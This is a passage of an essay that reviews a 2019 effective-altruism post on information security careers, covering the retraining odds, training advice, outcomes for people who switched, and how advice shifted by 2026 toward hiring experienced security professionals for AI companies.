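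| Gives up a very useful career | 10 | 1 | 6 | 56% |
| Employer could easily have hired someone as good | 4 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Present job does no more good than ordinary security work | 10 | 1 | 1 | Any chance at all |

The last case describes many software engineers at large technology companies. If securing a company's products does about as much good as building them, an engineer who switches to security gives up little and gains a chance at more valuable work. An AI safety researcher or a biologist working on pandemics has much more to lose. The post's preference for people with a technical background makes sense because they would find the training easier and would often be leaving less valuable work.

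The formula leaves out training time. Suppose the numbers are yearly, and the person has ten years to plan for and spends the first two on training and ordinary security work worth 1 a year. If those who fail to get a direct role stay in ordinary security, the chance of a direct role needed to justify retraining rises from 22% to 28%. If they return to their old career after two years without a setback, it falls to 7%. The bet therefore depends heavily on whether a person can go back. An employee on a temporary transfer can do so easily, while an academic who has stopped publishing may not be able to.

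Nobody in 2019 could have estimated p with much confidence. Growth from 3 jobs to 25, the threshold in the main forecast, would have meant 22 new ones. If 100 readers had retrained and taken all 22, their average chance of getting one would have been 22%, about the break-even point in the starting example. Many more than 22 jobs appeared, but former intelligence officers and other outsiders competed for them.

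### Where should a newcomer train?

Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was that the best place to train was on a top industry security team, such as the one at Google or another big technology company, or "maybe" at a government agency such as the NSA or GCHQ. They said the people they had consulted disagreed about this. A commenter added that the best preparation would involve many different kinds of problem, defence against very capable attackers and some need to invent new solutions.

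One commenter, who had run security for a start-up, thought a trainee needed good technical mentoring, practice in attacking systems, and experience of responding to real attacks and getting non-technical colleagues to adopt security measures. The commenter recommended specialist firms such as Trail of Bits, NCC Group and FireEye. Large companies might offer the best mentoring, the commenter thought, but some of their technical security staff never learn to deal with ordinary users because other staff do that. The commenter did not generally recommend start-ups, because most do not value security.

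That commenter thought there was no substitute for learning to attack a system. Bloomfield gave attacking skills less weight, and thought defensive jobs were ideal for gaining the broad skills that high-impact organisations were most likely to need. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems to find weaknesses, may never have to deal with the effects of the fixes. Bloomfield's advice seems better for the only security officer at a small charity. The commenter's advice suits someone who hopes to protect an AI company from foreign states. Chaver says that organisations developing defences for AI infrastructure need people who can attack systems as capably as a state can.

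Bloomfield also warned against starting at a small high-impact organisation, because it may have nobody who can teach a beginner. Bloomfield advised newcomers to spend their first few years somewhere with good security practices and experienced colleagues, such as a technology company, a bank or a security consultancy, and to choose an employer for its mission later. A degree helps but isn't essential, and many people move into security from IT support or programming. This advice is sensible, but a beginner who follows it will probably do little about catastrophic risk for several years.

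In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Schneier said that students always asked for the "best" path and that he told them not to use the word, because someone miserable in the best career would do more good in the second best. He recommended wandering through the field and following one's curiosity. Unlike medicine or law, security had no fixed career path.

Schneier's advice doesn't fit well with effective altruism, which holds that some jobs do far more good than others. He cared less about what people did than that they did something, since every part of the problem needed somebody. Someone who took a random path through security in 2019 would probably have had an enjoyable and well-paid career, but would not have been especially likely to end up protecting an AI company's model weights. His point about motivation is stronger, because security takes years to learn and a person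 who finds it dull is unlikely to become good enough for the jobs the post described.

The authors thought the training would be hard, mostly because the work is technically difficult. When a reader asked how much talent it required, the reply put the bar closer to not having struggled with maths at school than to being four standard deviations above average. By that standard, many people could try.

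### Should the movement have recruited experts instead?

Another commenter thought it might be worth trying to interest people already advanced in security in catastrophic risk, as well as encouraging newcomers. The commenter, who had done a little security work and once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that studying was a less reliable way to become good at security than at machine learning. A newcomer might learn to secure web browsers and still struggle to apply the lessons to something as different as biosecurity. The commenter called these claims bold and unsubstantiated.

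Security experts would already have the skills, but they might not accept effective altruists' views on catastrophic risk. The same commenter knew many people in security who thought those views were wrong, even though many of them worried about similar things, such as surveillance making a totalitarian state permanent. Someone replying from the authors' side also said that experienced security experts who could readily adapt to unusual threats had been hard to find.

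A commenter on Bloomfield's review gave the example of a company with altruistic goals that hired contractors to protect its mission and explained its motives clearly. The contractors instead wrote the kind of policies that reassure business customers, including a warning to staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The commenter sympathised with the contractors, because companies often pretend to care about more than money.

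Another reader drew a different conclusion from this story. If the contractors had the skills and only misunderstood the mission, a few people who understood both security and the mission could advise many organisations on choosing and managing contractors, and the movement would need relatively few security specialists of its own. The reader compared this to mental health, which matters a great deal to people trying to do good, though that is no reason for many of them to become psychiatrists.

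This would work well for small charities, and it resembles the shared expert that Open Philanthropy had wanted to hire. It is less suitable for an AI company, which needs people to build and run its defences every day.

### What happened to the people who tried?

The post's clearest known effect on a reader's career is a six-month security rotation at Google that one commenter was about to start. Someone later asked the commenter how the transition had gone and where it had led, but got no reply.

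Jeffrey Ladish was on Anthropic's security team by May 2022, according to *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which he wrote with Heim as a follow-up to the 2019 post. But he had commented on the earlier post before publication, so he hardly counts as someone it persuaded.

The EA Forum's *Information security* page lists a more negative account from February 2022. Its author had been glad to learn that security was a promising career for people who wanted to do good, and quickly found a junior job at a large consultancy. After a year and five projects, the author advised others against doing the same. Consultants would ask whether a client had installed a certain product and declare the system highly insecure if it hadn't. They also scored clients' security from 1 to 5 by intuition, then used the scores in elaborate calculations. The author had learned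 little that would help with the world's most pressing problems, and thought people would do better to teach themselves and practise hacking.

That account came from one person at one firm, but several people who replied had similar complaints. One, who had spent about six years building security products, thought almost the whole industry was helping companies tick boxes and never intended to work in security again. Another, a security specialist at a European energy company, defended some of the tougher professional certificates but agreed about the consultants. These accounts support the post's claim that security work was easy to find in those years, but cast doubt on its claim that the work would be engaging.

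In March 2023 Jason Clinton, who led a security team at Google, started a book club for effective altruists who wanted to move into security. It met every two weeks for 22 weeks to discuss a book on Google's methods. At Google, the same reading formed the first five months of an 18-month programme that had turned software engineers into security engineers. Clinton thought participants needed about three years of practical engineering experience and that new graduates would struggle.

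Clinton became Anthropic's chief information security officer that same year, after more than a decade at Google, according to IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton*. His career shows that people with ties to effective altruism could reach the most important jobs in the field, but he was already a senior professional when he joined Anthropic.

Nobody appears to have tracked people who retrained because of the post and counted how many found direct roles. A survey advertised in the post's comments asked people considering the career about barriers to entry, especially money, but it would not have shown how many later succeeded. The surviving stories can't show this either, because people who tried security, disliked it and went back to their old jobs had little reason to write about it. So p, the most important value in the calculation, is still unknown.

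### The turn towards experienced people

A May 2024 essay listed on the same EA Forum page argued that too many security specialists would be bad even for security. Its author had mentored effective altruists on technology careers for several years, was now often asked how to retrain in security, and worried about the enthusiasm for the field. The essay argued that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be more secure than one with a security team and no other technologists, because people who know how systems work build ones that are easier to protect. It concluded that software engineers and IT staff should not feel they had to switch.

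80,000 Hours changed its advice more sharply. In 2023 it wanted more altruistically motivated people to enter the field and asked only that they have some technical knack and would be happy doing the work. In 2026 80,000 Hours described AI security as a much better fit for people with security experience, who could start applying for jobs at once. It gave three main reasons:

- Most people can pick up the necessary knowledge of AI much faster than they can learn security. Much of it is conceptual, and they can teach themselves or learn on the job.
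- The habit of thinking like an attacker takes time and practice to develop, and the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to acquire it.
- Most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little practical experience of security, and sometimes reinvent what security experts already know. Early research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, for example, largely overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, an established way of confining suspect software.

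Chaver similarly thinks the field most lacks mid-career security engineers from leading AI companies, large cloud providers or national security. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people changing jobs, and is also interested in funding programmes that would teach security engineers about the risks of AI.

Training courses have also shifted towards people who already work in security. In August 2025 the AI Security Bootcamp in London spent four weeks teaching security to AI safety researchers and engineers, starting with basics such as cryptography and networks. Its second run, in Singapore in April 2026, was aimed at experienced security professionals and taught them about protecting advanced AI in seven days. A later course in Las Vegas was for the same group, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, as was a four-month research programme described in the board's *Heron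 AI Security Fellowship*.

The shorter course is consistent with the claim that AI is easier to learn than security, but it may be shorter because working professionals cannot take a month off. Nobody seems to have tested the claim by training both groups and comparing them. The claim is plausible for most of the jobs, because a stolen password or a badly configured server works much the same way at an AI company as at a bank.

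The new advice largely agrees with the 2019 commenter who wanted to recruit experts. The commenter worried about winning them over, but this is probably less of a problem now, because security professionals no longer need to accept an unusual philosophy to see that AI companies attract spies.

Despite the change, the original advice may have been right for those who took it. A software engineer who moved into security in 2019 and stayed would have about seven years' experience by 2026, and could be the sort of mid-career engineer Chaver is looking for. The 2023 recruits are in a more awkward position. After three years they have some experience, but 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people and especially values those who can manage others.

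### Starting from scratch in 2026

Security jobs seem to have been easier for beginners to get a few years ago. The consultant who wrote in February 2022 had colleagues who had joined with no IT experience, and thought it would probably never be easier to get a security job. By contrast, Google's 2025 advert for a *Security Engineer, AI Protection* required two years of experience in security engineering, two in assessing systems or analysing threats, and two in programming. These periods could overlap, but a new graduate would rarely have any of them. Those who qualify are still paid very well. In 2026 Google offered between $147,000 and $211,000, plus bonus and shares, for a security engineer working on insider threats.

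Google's job adverts are a poor guide to the whole profession because many other employers have lower hiring standards. Coker reported that the 2026 fall in US security job postings was especially large for leadership posts, so it did not affect only beginners.

Pursuit, a non-profit that trains people for technology jobs, placed some of its trainees by persuading security chiefs to look for junior work in their organisations. One trainee became an associate at the security company Red Canary, where he wrote several programs for detecting attacks and was mentoring a newer colleague within a year. The investment firm Blackstone took three others. Training organisations publicise their successes, so these cases are weak evidence of a typical applicant's chances. But they suggest that a beginner may now need someone inside the company to argue for creating the job.

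AI could make such jobs even scarcer. Schneier predicted in 2019 that computers would take over some security work without hurting the people who did it, because those people would move to tasks that only humans could do. That move is easier for an experienced engineer than for someone whose first job would have consisted of the automated tasks. At Anthropic, an AI system already does much of the reviewing of new designs for weaknesses. Junior staff can learn a lot from such routine reviews, so a company that automates them may save money now but find it harder to train senior staff later.

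Others expect AI to change the number of people needed rather than replace them outright. In *I've worked in cybersecurity for 20 years*, cloudsecurityguy argues that the better question is how much work one professional using AI will eventually be able to do. If one person can do three times as much, employers will need fewer people unless the amount of work also triples, which it might, since attackers have the same tools.

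80,000 Hours still sees some openings for people early in their careers. It suggests joining a technical AI fellowship, working at a leading academic or research organisation, or quickly becoming an expert in one narrow area, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. The last suggestion is almost the opposite of Schneier's advice to wander, and differs from Bloomfield's advice to build broad skills first. A narrow specialist can become useful sooner but has fewer alternatives if their method doesn't work. Chaver is less worried about this because many of the same techniques apply across the problems on the shortlist.

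A weaker job market affects a beginner's finances more than the altruistic calculation. In the example with D = 10 and A = 3, the chance needed rises only from 22% to 30% even if ordinary security work does no good (F = 0). But someone who can't get a first job in security loses both the fallback and the usual route to a direct role. In 2026 a beginner would therefore be wise to apply for security jobs before giving up another career, and to use the response to help judge the odds.
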